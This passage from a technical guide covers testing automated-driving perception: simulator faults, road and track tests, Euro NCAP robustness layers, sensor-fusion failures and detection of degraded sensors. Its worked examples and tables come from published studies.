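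### When the search finds faults of the simulator

A search algorithm looks for anything that makes the car fail, whether the cause is a weakness in the car or a defect in the simulator. Suppose a team searches a reconstructed street for the swerve most likely to make the software miss a pedestrian. One swerve takes the car far from the path along which the street was recorded, where the reconstruction blurs the pedestrian into the background, and the detector misses her. The algorithm counts this as a success and tries similar swerves. Overnight, it finds hundreds of failures, all caused by the same blurring.

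Such faults also distort estimates of crash probability. In the five-frame example, the true rate was 0.8 crashes per million runs. If a rendering fault causes a crash in one run in 10,000, the estimate rises to about 100 per million, and nearly all of the reported risk comes from the fault.

The team should first repeat the failing run several times, since some simulators give different results for the same input. Someone then has to look at the sensor data from the seconds before the failure, where a smeared pedestrian or a car sunk into the road is usually obvious. Rebuilding the scene in a second simulator helps find less visible faults. The best evidence that the failure is real, short of a track test, is a real recording of a similar scene in which the software makes the same mistake. If an error model produced the failure, the team should check whether the real detector ever makes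 such a sequence of errors.

These checks remove false alarms, but they can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. If simulated laser pulses pass through smoke without an echo, the simulated car will never brake because it mistakes smoke for an obstacle, however long the search runs. Engineers can discover the missing echo only by recording real smoke with the car's own LiDAR.

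## Testing on vehicle hardware, test tracks and roads

A team can run thousands of recordings and simulations overnight, but a test with a real car needs a driver, a suitable road and often the right weather. If recordings and simulations reliably showed which conditions make a car drive badly, the team would need a real car only to confirm the worst cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested whether they do by applying 72 perturbations at three levels: on recorded data, on a car's own computers, and on the car's live sensor data as it drove.

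### The same perturbations on a recording and on the road

The team tested two driving systems in a Volkswagen Passat, which drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly blocking its lane. One system was a small neural network, based on a 2016 design called DAVE-2, that turned each camera image directly into a steering command. The other removed the ground points from LiDAR data, grouped the remaining points into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and planned a path around the boxes.

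The study comprised more than 740 test executions:

| Level | Executions | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level test on a 128-second recording | 298 | Changes in the steering commands or the detected objects |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | 298 | Time the car's computers took to apply each perturbation |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop test | 119 | Whether the car finished its route, and how it failed if not |
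| Drives with a retrained camera network | 30 | The same, mostly in real adverse conditions |

Some perturbations that looked mild on the recording made the car fail, and some that looked severe did not:

| Perturbation | Effect on the recording | Result on the moving car |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (camera) | Typical steering error of 18° | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
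| Raindrops (camera) | Typical steering error of 51° | Finished at the highest severity |
| Impulse noise (LiDAR) | Software kept 96% of its detections | Failed at all three severities |
| Randomly thinned points (LiDAR) | Software kept 74% | Finished at the highest severity |
| Missing beams (LiDAR) | Software kept 75% | Collided at two of three severities |

The angles are turns of the steering wheel, converted from the study's mean squared errors of 0.10 and 0.80.

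An average steering error doesn't show the direction of the error or how long it lasts. With typical steering gear, an 18° error that stays on one side for two seconds moves a car at 20 km/h almost half a metre sideways. A larger error that alternates between left and right may largely cancel out. In a test on recorded images, the drift never builds up because each image shows the road from the original path.

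The researchers suspect that even brief gaps in detection were enough to cause collisions in the LiDAR tests. During completed runs, the software detected vehicles within five metres of the car at least 94% of the time on average, but it sometimes lost parked cars for a few frames. The LiDAR delivered five point clouds a second, so the car moved 1.1 metres between one and the next.

Results on the recording still partly predicted failures on the road. The team measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the perturbations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation with road failure was 0.56 for steering error on the recording and 0.40 for lost LiDAR detections. A team can therefore use model-level tests to find likely problems, but a good result doesn't justify skipping the road test.

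These results come from one street at one low speed. The camera network is far smaller than those in current production systems, and the LiDAR system has no learned detector. Failures clustered at particular places, such as the middle of the route, so the perturbations might rank differently on another street. The team appears to have driven each perturbation only once per severity level, so a repeat could reverse either camera example in the table. The overall mismatch is better supported because it appears across dozens of perturbations.

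### Limits set by the car's computers

On a moving car, each perturbation of the sensor data has to finish before the next measurement arrives. The camera recorded 30 images a second and the LiDAR five point clouds, which left 33 milliseconds per image and 200 per point cloud. Adding artificial fog to a camera image took 288 milliseconds. Six LiDAR perturbations, all of them detailed simulations of snow, rain or fog, took longer than 200 milliseconds on average, and the slowest took 36 seconds per point cloud.

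The car therefore drove only through simplified weather, such as the fog model that deletes points at random. That model led to a collision at every severity. On the recording, it had also removed 23% of detections, compared with 12% and 5% for the two detailed fog models. The models share no physical scale, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which came closest to real fog.

Perturbing the data delays them, even when it finishes within the time limit. Testers should therefore include a control run that delays the data by the same amount without changing them. If the car fails that run too, the delay may be the cause.

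Hardware-in-the-loop tests can also show whether the perception software runs fast enough on the vehicle's computer. Heavy rain or smoke can add thousands of stray LiDAR points, and software that has to group them may take longer per frame than in clear air. This delay would not show up in tests on a fast office computer. At 20 m/s, an extra 100 milliseconds uses up 2 of the 20 metres that the stopping calculation allowed for missed detections.

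### Retraining and real weather

The Munich team also retrained the camera network on its original images plus one randomly perturbed copy of each. They then tested each version three times in each of five conditions: normal weather, a wet road, mud on the windscreen, raindrops and sun glare. The retrained version finished all 15 runs. The original finished all three runs in normal weather but only one of the 12 in difficult conditions.

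This is encouraging evidence that crude artificial perturbations can prepare a network for real ones. But both versions had learned to drive on this street, and the retrained one had about twice as many training images. A fairer comparison would train the original on an equal number of extra ordinary images and test both versions on an unfamiliar road.

### Weather chambers, soft targets and real weather

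In a fog or rain chamber, nozzles fill a hall or tunnel with droplets while instruments measure the visibility or rain rate. Testers park the car at one end, set up targets at known distances and record what the sensors return as the density rises. A proposal published by Driving Vision News (2023) would extend DIN SAE SPEC 91471, an existing framework for testing LiDAR, to severe weather. Its targets include panels one metre square that reflect 10%, 50% or 80% of the light. With these panels, testers can measure how the weather affects the sensor separately from how well the software recognises a person. They can then use the results to calibrate artificial fog.

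Most fog chambers are short, and thicker fog doesn't fully compensate for the shorter distance. With an attenuation of 0.1 per metre, a laser pulse keeps 0.25% of its energy over the round trip to a target 30 metres away. The share is the same for a target 100 metres away in thinner fog of 0.03 per metre. But a pedestrian at 100 metres returns only about a tenth as many points as one at 30 metres, and the thicker fog produces stronger echoes from just in front of the sensor. A short chamber also leaves no room to brake from road speed.

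A test track gives testers room to drive towards a soft target (a dummy pedestrian or a padded imitation car on a moving platform) that the test car can hit safely. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), the test protocol of the European consumer safety programme, requires the car to stay within 5 centimetres of its planned line on straight approaches. Driving robots make this accuracy possible. Precise satellite positioning gives the true distance to the target throughout the run, which testers can compare with the distance the software reported.

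Artificial targets are a weakness of track tests. Perception software learns from real people and cars, so it may not recognise a standard dummy as a person once a tester alters the dummy's appearance. For this reason, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues left changes of appearance out of their track tests in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*. If a car fails to brake for a dummy in unusual clothes, testers should repeat the run with the same dummy in plain clothes before blaming the clothing.

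Real weather includes effects that chambers and perturbations often leave out, such as spray from other vehicles or low sun reflected by a wet road. But testers can't schedule it, and they can't put a pedestrian in front of a car on a public road. They can keep a dummy and a stretch of track ready for foggy mornings and measure the visibility during every run. On public roads, a team can record difficult weather while a safety driver supervises, then run each new software version on the recordings.

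### Reflective clothing and pedestrian braking

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation funded by car insurers, describe an unexpected failure on a test track. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket over black, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. Strips in these positions help human drivers recognise a walking person.

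The table gives the average speed reduction before impact, with low beams unless stated otherwise. A reduction of 100% means the car avoided the dummy.

| Clothing and light | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no street lighting | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Black, no street lighting, high beams | 40% | 68% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket, no street lighting | 0% | 53% | 100% |
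| Reflective strips, with or without street lighting | 0% | 0% | 100% in all but one run |

Across all conditions, the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Under 20 lux street lighting, the Mazda cut its speed by 84% for the dummy in plain black but didn't slow when the strips were added. Both the Honda and the Mazda braked for the dummy in black in at least some conditions, so the dummy itself wasn't the problem. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may break the figure into segments that the software doesn't recognise as a person. Two of the three models had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the cars that didn't respond to the dummy with strips had radar.

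The result doesn't transfer directly to road workers, whose reflective strips sit on bright fluorescent fabric, a combination Kidd and Spivey left for later research. Tests by the motoring organisation AAA suggest that the effect varies widely between cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that pedestrian safety systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts in 2025, up from none in 2019, but that high-visibility clothing could either improve avoidance or prevent detection completely. A test for this failure mode should therefore use several garments, including those that road workers and fire crews wear in the operating domain.

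### What Euro NCAP's 2026 tests vary

Euro NCAP runs its standard tests on a dry track, with no rain or snow, visibility above one kilometre and no driving towards direct sun. In 2026, it added "robustness layers", which are variations on the standard scenarios. Some change the movement of the car or target, and others make perception harder:

| Variation | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Daytime scenarios repeated at 1 lux | Manufacturer's data; track test possible |
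| Headlamp glare | Oncoming car stopped behind the pedestrian's path with its low beams on | Manufacturer's data; track test possible |
| Clutter | A bin, lamp post or two parked bicycles near the pedestrian's path | Manufacturer's data; track test possible |
| Obstruction | Parked vehicles that hide the pedestrian, in a new order | Manufacturer's data; track test possible |
| Sun glare | Low sun in daytime | Manufacturer's data only |
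| Weather | Rain, fog, or dirt and ice | Manufacturer's data only |
| Type or appearance of target | A standing scooter instead of a bicycle, or different colours and accessories | Manufacturer's data only |

The track set-ups are exact enough for another team to copy. For example, Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) places a bin 2.5 metres from the centreline of the car's path and 1 to 1.5 metres before the pedestrian's path.

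The requirements for weather, sun glare and appearance are much looser. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each case a manufacturer claims, such as pedestrians in bad weather. The form also has fields for detection rates and distances driven, but it sets no minimum and allows blanks. A manufacturer whose system detected pedestrians in only one in ten foggy encounters could still find three good clips. A high rating is therefore strong evidence about braking in clear conditions but weak evidence about fog or glare.

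The variations also carry little weight in the rating. Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, put the robustness layers at about 10% of the score for frontal collisions, with 80% for the standard range of tests and 10% for more demanding speeds and impact positions. Their early track research suggests that the variations still deserve attention. A parked car, a few traffic cones or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced the braking response in some cars that did well in the basic scenario. Changes in the target's speed, heading or starting position had a large effect more often than these additions did.

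Perez and colleagues tested one production camera and one radar separately from any braking system. Darkness sharply reduced the camera's detection rate and barely affected the radar's. Clutter made little difference to either, but the targets were cars, while much of the early research on clutter used pedestrians.

### Running new software silently in a fleet

Some failures are too rare to appear in a few hundred track runs. To look for them, a company can run new perception software on cars already in use while the existing software or a human driver controls the car, a method often called shadow mode. The car saves its sensor data whenever the new software's output differs from the old software's, or when the new software would have braked hard and the driver did not.

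A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 40 kilometres a day covers 400,000 kilometres daily. If the new software reports a phantom obstacle once per million kilometres, the fleet will encounter the error about every two and a half days. When the two software versions disagree, later frames often show which was wrong. For example, if the car passes a pedestrian at close range, engineers can work out where she was when the car was 63 metres away and check whether the new software had detected her by then.

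Like a test on recordings, silent running can't show how the car would have driven with the new software in control. Misses that both versions share also go unnoticed unless something else triggers a recording, such as hard braking by the driver. A fleet that drives mostly in sunny cities provides little evidence about snow.

### Deciding what needs a real car

Testing on a real car is most useful when the outcome depends on the physics of the sensors or the car's own motion. Recordings or simulations usually expose weaknesses in the software's logic faster.

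| Failure mode | What recordings or simulation can test | What needs the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night | Whether the tracker keeps her direction when her classification changes | How she appears under the car's own headlamps |
| Vehicle ahead lost in low sun | Length of detection gaps in recordings of real glare | Stray light in this windscreen and lens |
| Heavy smoke across a lane | Whether the planner slows for a given visibility | Echoes from smoke in this LiDAR |
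| Deep water on the road | Whether the planner stops once the software reports a dangerous depth | How accurately the sensors judge the depth |
| Unusual object in clear weather | Whether the detector recognises recordings of it | A final check that the car brakes |

Track time is scarce, so the order of the runs matters. A sensible order is:

1. Measure the sensors with the car parked in real or artificial fog, smoke or glare. These runs are quick and safe, and if the perturbations turn out to be too mild, the team can correct them before relying on them.
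2. Drive the standard scenario in clear conditions, both with and without the target, to check the set-up and provide a baseline.
3. Test the entries with the most severe consequences whose simulated results lie close to the pass mark. If the simulated car stops 1 metre short of a firefighter, a small error in the simulation could hide a collision. A margin of 20 metres leaves more room for error.
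4. Test a random selection of conditions that the software handled well on recordings. The high-pass filter in the Munich study would never have reached the road if the team had driven only with the worst perturbations.

Within each scenario, testers can save runs by repeatedly halving the range of test values, as in the simulated search for the shortest dangerous gap. With nine test speeds between 20 and 60 km/h, three or four runs are enough to find the highest speed at which a car still stops. The Munich team started at the highest severity and tried lower ones only after a failure. Both methods assume that a car that passes a harder test will also pass an easier one, so testers should use a few runs to check this.

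### Why one successful run proves little

A car that fails in three out of ten approaches will pass a single test 70% of the time. If a standard test without robustness layers falls short of the predicted result, Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. The same car would then pass 85% of the time. This rule protects manufacturers from an unlucky run but makes an unreliable system easier to miss.

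Kidd and Spivey moved on from a condition once a car had stopped or almost stopped in two consecutive runs. The Subaru made 53 runs across 26 conditions, about two each. Its only collision occurred in the condition with reflective strips and 10 lux of street lighting, and a single run in that condition could easily have missed it.

Small differences between runs can change the result of a test. The dummy may start a tenth of a second late, a cloud may dim the light, or the camera may capture its first clear image of the target one frame later. Repeated runs show how much these differences matter, although the number needed depends on how rare the failure has to be. Testers should also record how far short of the target the car stopped, because a pass alone doesn't show how close it came. Five stops between 3 and 4 metres short are much better evidence that the car stops reliably than five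 between 20 centimetres and 6 metres short.

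## Testing sensor fusion

In fog, a car's LiDAR may miss a pedestrian its radar still detects. Sensor fusion should then keep the pedestrian in the car's model of the road, but the fusion software can also discard the radar's correct measurement. Testing each sensor separately doesn't show which will happen, so a team also has to test the sensors and fusion software together.

### Where fusion can lose a correct detection

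Early fusion combines the sensors' data before the software looks for objects. For example, the software may use the camera image to label each LiDAR point as person, car or road, and then search the labelled points. If a blurred image leads it to label a pedestrian's points as road, the detector may ignore her even though the LiDAR measured her correctly. If the camera has shifted in its mount, the software may give her label to points on the wall behind her.

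In middle fusion, neural networks turn each sensor's data into features, which are numerical descriptions of shapes and textures. The software then merges the features, often on a shared bird's-eye-view map, and uses the merged features to detect objects. During training, the network learns how much to rely on each sensor. LiDAR measures distance so well that the network may come to depend on it almost entirely and be unable to use a good camera image when the LiDAR fails.

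In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software combines the resulting lists of objects. It must match camera detections to LiDAR detections and decide what to do with any that have no match. Suppose each sensor misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, independently of the other. If the car brakes for a pedestrian reported by either sensor, it misses 1 in a million. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses about 2 in 1,000. Developers may still require agreement because it removes most false alarms.

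A similar requirement can be hidden inside a neural network. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, explain that camera–radar detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. Such a detector would discard the radar measurements of a pedestrian the camera had missed.

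### A sequence of fusion tests

The team first runs the fused system on an unaltered recording, then a detector for each sensor alone on the same recording. The single-sensor results are the baseline for every later test, so the team has to repeat the single-sensor runs whenever it degrades a sensor.

| Test | Change to the data | What to record besides the pass-mark results |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one sensor | Send no data, empty data, or the last frame over and over | Objects that the remaining sensor detects alone but fusion loses |
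| Degrade one sensor | Raise the severity step by step | Severity at which fusion does worse than the best single sensor |
| Degrade several together | Apply the same fog, rain or smoke to all of them | Objects missed by each sensor, by all sensors, and by fusion |
| Shift the calibration | Rotate or move one sensor's data relative to the others | Objects matched wrongly, reported twice or dropped |
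| Delay one stream | Hold back one sensor's data, with correct and with wrong timestamps | Errors in position and speed, especially while the car turns |
| Create a contradiction | Add or delete an object in one sensor's data | Which sensor the software followed, and whether it was right |

The team should compare the results object by object, because totals can hide failures that fusion introduces. Suppose that in 200 foggy approaches to a pedestrian, the LiDAR alone meets the pass mark in 180 and the fused system in 185. Fusion may have corrected 14 of the LiDAR's 20 failures but caused 9 new ones, which engineers need to examine.

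Testers also need the intermediate results, such as each sensor's detections and the matches between them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* that faults in several modules can lead to a fusion failure. If a pedestrian is missing from the final object list, the list doesn't show whether a detector missed her or the matching step dropped her.

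### Removing or degrading one sensor

Removing the LiDAR data is a simple test, and many published detectors fail it. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested seven standard camera–LiDAR detectors with intact camera images and no LiDAR data. All seven scored an mAP of 0.1 or less out of 100. The table compares one of them, BEVFusion, with a camera detector (DETR3D) and a LiDAR detector (CenterPoint).

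| Condition | Cameras alone | LiDAR alone | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 34.3 | 56.3 | 66.9 |
| No LiDAR data | 34.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiDAR with a narrowed field of view | 34.3 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| No camera images | 0.0 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| Artificial snow, level 4 of 5 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 |

With a narrowed LiDAR view, BEVFusion did better than the LiDAR detector but much worse than the camera detector. In level 4 snow, which affected both sensors, it did worse than the LiDAR detector. The detectors were designed separately, so some of the difference may come from their design. A team can avoid this problem by comparing its own fusion system with single-sensor versions of it.

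Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained the camera part of the network on its own, then removed the LiDAR from a quarter of the training samples and the cameras from another quarter. Their version of BEVFusion scored 32.8 without LiDAR and 68.3 on unaltered data. When they left the samples without LiDAR out of training, it scored only 5.2 without LiDAR. The network was trained for missing LiDAR but not, under this scheme, for artificial fog and rain, so its gains in fog and rain are better evidence of general robustness. In level 4 snow, it scored 12.1, barely more than the LiDAR detector.

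Detectors that combine cameras and radar can depend more on the camera. Zhou and colleagues tested two of them, RADIANT and CRN, by blurring the front camera's images or corrupting the radar data. The strongest Gaussian blur cut both detectors' mAP by about 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. Scores on uncorrupted data differed between the camera and radar tests, so only the relative losses are comparable.

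The small loss from missing radar points may only mean that the detectors make little use of radar, not that they are robust. Nearly every kind of strong blur lowered RADIANT's score to about 0.27. If that score covers all six cameras on the nuScenes cars, the detector had probably lost almost everything in front and was still scoring on the other five views. The radar data was intact throughout but did not make up for the loss. A team that relies on radar in fog should therefore check how many objects its system detects when the camera image is unusable, as well as how much performance it loses when radar data is missing.

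A sensor can also degrade for only some objects in a scene. *SARFusion* (2026) distinguishes weather and lighting, which often affect everything in view, from obstruction and distance, which affect individual objects. Software that relies less on the camera for the whole scene could miss a pedestrian whom only the camera can detect. The test set should therefore include cases where only part of the view is degraded, such as mud on the lens that blocks one side of the road.

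### Shifting calibration and timing

In the earlier example, a 1° calibration error made fusion match a pedestrian to the wrong LiDAR points. A delay can have the same effect. When a car turns at 20° per second, a camera stream that is a tenth of a second late is misaligned by 2°, or 1.4 metres at a distance of 40 metres. The software can allow for the car's own movement if the late data has the correct timestamp, but not if the timestamp is wrong, so the two cases need separate tests. The perception software may also cause the delay itself. *ADPerf* tests this in Apollo by modifying the LiDAR point cloud and measuring how long perception takes.

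*MultiCorrupt* (2024) included calibration and timing errors in a wider fusion benchmark. The 2022 toolkit for camera–LiDAR fusion had already simulated missing and misaligned data. *MultiCorrupt* added weather and graded severity, with ten corruptions at three levels each. It applies matching fog to both sensors, at visibilities of about 300, 150 and 50 metres. Later work, including *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) and the Munich road tests, uses the benchmark.

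The benchmark's developers tested five detectors that merge features inside the network. The table gives the share of its clean detection score (NDS) that each detector kept, averaged over the three levels.

| Detector | Fog | Missing camera frames | Fewer LiDAR beams | Shifted calibration | Timing errors | All ten corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 81% | 97% | 79% | 81% | 79% | 87% |
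| SparseFusion | 77% | 95% | 69% | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| BEVFusion | 75% | 97% | 68% | 71% | 74% | 83% |
| TransFusion | 75% | 99% | 63% | 69% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepInteraction | 58% | 84% | 66% | 73% | 77% | 80% |

The developers attribute the differences mainly to how each network combines its sensors. CMT keeps the camera and LiDAR features separate for longer and was trained with some sensors missing. DeepInteraction mixes the features early and gives them equal weight, so corrupted data from one sensor affects the other's features. TransFusion uses only LiDAR to choose where to look for objects, which makes it sensitive to missing beams.

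The calibration and timing scores understate the damage because only part of the data was altered. The calibration tests applied rotations of 1°, 2° and 3° to 20%, 40% and 60% of the data. If the unaltered frames kept their full score and the total were a simple average, BEVFusion would have kept only about a quarter of its score on the misaligned frames. A release test should score altered frames separately.

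MultiCorrupt also never removes all LiDAR data. At its highest severity, the sensor keeps either 4 of its 32 beams or 10% of its points. SparseFusion ranks second in the table, yet it scored zero when Zhang and colleagues removed all LiDAR data.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) treats published scores only as context because benchmarks with the same name can differ. For example, Song and colleagues report an average score of 55.9 for CenterPoint over five levels of artificial snow, while Zhang and colleagues report 27.9, although both name nuScenes-C as their benchmark.

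### Making the sensors contradict each other

A life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus looks like a pedestrian in a camera image, while LiDAR correctly measures a flat surface. A very dark car may return too few laser pulses for LiDAR to detect it but be obvious in the image. The test set needs both kinds of case, because software that always relies on the same sensor would pass the cases where that sensor is right without resolving any contradiction.

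Testers can create such cases from recordings by deleting a pedestrian's LiDAR points but leaving her in the camera image, or the reverse. They should vary her distance and how long the sensors disagree. A fusion system might keep tracking a pedestrian for half a second after the LiDAR loses her, then drop her even though the camera still detects her. Under the earlier pass mark of one second at 20 m/s, a two-second disagreement would expose this failure, but a half-second one would be too short.

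### Sensor faults in a complete driving system

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how sensor faults affect driving. They tested Apollo, which runs separate detectors on camera and LiDAR data and then fuses the results. Their method, FADE, simulates 16 camera faults and 8 LiDAR faults. For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran them with and without it. They counted a violation only if the car drove safely in the same scenario without the fault. A search algorithm adjusted each fault's details, such as the angle of a knocked sensor, to make the driving more dangerous.

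The table gives the average number of violations per 100 scenarios over ten repetitions.

| Fault | Camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned out of alignment | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens; rain, snow, mist or mud on the LiDAR | 10.2 | 85.8 |

Apollo performed well with a misaligned camera because it takes the positions of objects mainly from LiDAR. When the LiDAR was misaligned, the camera couldn't correct the error. Some information comes from only one type of sensor. For example, a reddish tint in the camera image made Apollo read green traffic lights as red, and a yellowish tint made it read yellow lights as green. LiDAR couldn't correct these errors because it doesn't detect colour.

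These counts don't measure how often failures happen on the road, because the search looked for harmful versions of each fault. They also group collisions with blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. A car that noticed its LiDAR was faulty and stopped safely would count as a failure because it didn't reach its destination. Tian and colleagues left the severity of violations to future work, but a team repeating the test should record it from the start.

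The researchers then reproduced some of the violations with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. For each of five faults, they selected ten simulated violations and repeated the selection five times. On average, 82% of the violations with a turned LiDAR also occurred on the real car, as did 60% of those with a partly covered camera. The highest share was 92%, for strong light shining on both sensors at once. The simulations were therefore a reasonable guide for these faults, although the researchers had picked ones that caused many violations.

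### When several sensors miss the same object

Strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a LiDAR at the same time, which makes it a source of common-cause failure. If even a small share of failures are common-cause, a second sensor loses most of its benefit.

Suppose again that the camera and the LiDAR each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If p is this miss rate and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, the rate at which both miss her is approximately

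P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With β = 0, the joint rate is one in a million. With β = 5%, the first term is 5 in 100,000 and the second is just under one in a million. The joint rate is then about 5.1 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the rate for independent sensors. To keep it below two in a million, the team would have to reduce the shared fraction to about 0.1%.

A third sensor adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the other two. If 5% of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, adding the third lowers the joint miss rate only from 5.1 to 5.0 in 100,000. Radar that still works in fog where the camera and LiDAR fail would lower the rate much further, provided that fusion keeps the radar's detections.

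That condition can matter more than the shared fraction. In the example, exactly one of the two sensors misses the pedestrian about 190 times in 100,000. If fusion wrongly discards the other sensor's detection in a tenth of those cases, the system misses another 19 pedestrians in 100,000, nearly four times as many as both sensors miss together. The joint miss rate is a lower limit on the miss rate of a system that depends on these two detectors.

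Heavy rain and smoke weaken both light and laser pulses, and mud thrown up by a lorry can cover every sensor on the front of the car. The camera and LiDAR networks can also both miss an unusual object in clear weather. If they learned from recordings of the same streets, neither may recognise a person in a large costume, even though both sensors captured the person clearly.

When sensors share a clock, they can have the same timing error, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Suppose the camera and LiDAR timestamps are both a tenth of a second off relative to the car's motion data. While the car turns at 20° per second, both sensors place a pedestrian 40 metres away at the same wrong point, 1.4 metres from her true position. Testers should therefore shift the camera and LiDAR timestamps together as well as one at a time, and compare the measured positions with her true position.

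### Estimating the shared fraction

The estimate requires paired data, in which both sensors observe the same pedestrian at the same time. For each approach, testers record whether each sensor alone met the pass mark. They should count approaches and not frames, because ten consecutive missed frames usually have one cause. Suppose 100,000 approaches give these results:

| | LiDAR detects her in time | LiDAR misses her |
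|---|---|---|
| **Camera detects her in time** | 99,805 | 95 |
| **Camera misses her** | 95 | 5 |

Each sensor missed 100 pedestrians, including five that both missed. If the sensors failed independently, we would expect about 0.1 joint misses, so nearly all five probably have a shared cause. This means about 5% of each sensor's misses are shared, though the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11% because there are so few joint misses. Even if the testers had found none, the shared fraction could still be as high as 3%, which would make the joint miss rate thirty times higher than if the sensors failed independently.

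If the sensors have different miss rates, the fraction of misses they share depends on which sensor's misses the team divides by. Five joint misses are 5% of 100 LiDAR misses but only 1.25% of 400 camera misses. In that case, the joint miss rate is clearer to report.

The team should also separate the results by condition. Suppose 1% of approaches are in heavy rain, and each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 1 in 2,000 the rest of the time. Each sensor's overall miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each condition, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 2.5 times in 100,000, and 99% of these joint misses happen in the rain. So recording more rain and smoke is the quickest way to find joint misses. The team must then weight each condition by how often the car encounters it, or it will greatly overestimate the joint miss rate.

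If annotators mark only the objects they can see in the camera and LiDAR data, they will not label a pedestrian whom neither sensor shows, so the team will not count the joint miss. Satellite positioning on a test track, or later frames of a road recording, can supply the pedestrian's true position. In dense smoke, even the later frames may not show the pedestrian, so the team needs a staged test or a reference sensor outside the smoke.

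## Testing whether the system notices that it cannot see

Dense smoke can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car, in which case no method of fusing the sensor data can detect her. The car can still avoid hitting her if its software detects that the sensors' range has become too short and either warns the driver in time or slows the car. Engineers call this function degradation detection. It needs its own tests because the perception software can output an empty list of objects both when the road is empty and when the road is hidden from the sensors.

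### Signs that a sensor has stopped seeing

The simplest methods check the raw data. Mud on a lens stays in the same place in the image while the road moves past, so software can look for pixels that hardly change over several seconds of driving. Large areas of pure white suggest glare. A LiDAR should receive echoes from the road at predictable distances. If those echoes are missing, or if a dense cluster of echoes appears just in front of the car, the cause may be spray or smoke.

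Software can also estimate visibility from contrast. In fog, the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the road around it shrinks by a factor of e^(−σd) over a distance d, where σ is the attenuation per metre. If the camera measures a difference of 40 units at 20 metres and 15 units at 40 metres, then

σ = ln(40/15) / (40 − 20) = 0.049 per metre

which corresponds to a visibility of about 60 metres. The estimate assumes that both markings would look equally bright in clear air.

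Checks that average over the whole image can miss a small but critical area. With a typical camera, a car 60 metres ahead might cover 30 by 25 pixels, less than 0.1% of a 1,280 by 960 image. Low sun just above that car can hide it while the average contrast stays normal. The test set therefore needs cases where glare affects only the area around the vehicle ahead.

If a car has several kinds of sensor, the software can compare what they detect. For example, if the camera usually confirms nine of every ten vehicles that the radar tracks beyond 50 metres but suddenly confirms only two, the camera has probably degraded. The comparison fails when one condition affects both sensors, because the outputs of a camera and a LiDAR still match when both detect nothing. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, or check whether a sign on its map appears in the image, but low sun may affect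 all the forward cameras at once.

Uncertainty estimates come from the perception networks themselves. One method trains several networks for the same task and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but this doesn't help when they all miss the same object, as in the NIST stop-sign tests. A detector gives confidence scores only to the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses has no score. Estimating the probability that each patch of road ahead is free is more useful. A lane hidden by smoke should then get a value that reflects the lack of information, rather than count as free because the software found nothing in it.

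Detectors of unfamiliar input measure how far an image lies from the training data. If x is the list of features a network extracts from the image, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features in training, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, not how poor the visibility is. A carnival float in clear weather is unfamiliar, although the camera records it clearly. Fog is familiar to a network trained on foggy images, even if the network can't detect a pedestrian in it beyond 40 metres.

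A manufacturer can also train a network directly on labelled examples of glare, fog and dust. Such a network may not recognise a condition that nobody labelled, so a team that trained on fog should test smoke separately.

### Counting missed degradations and false alarms

To score a degradation detector, testers first have to define when conditions count as degraded. A practical definition is that the perception system no longer meets its pass mark at the car's current speed. Testers can check this with a target at a known distance, independently of the detector's output.

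They should then count episodes:

missed-degradation rate = degraded episodes without a timely warning / all degraded episodes

false-alarm rate = warnings outside degraded episodes / hours driven

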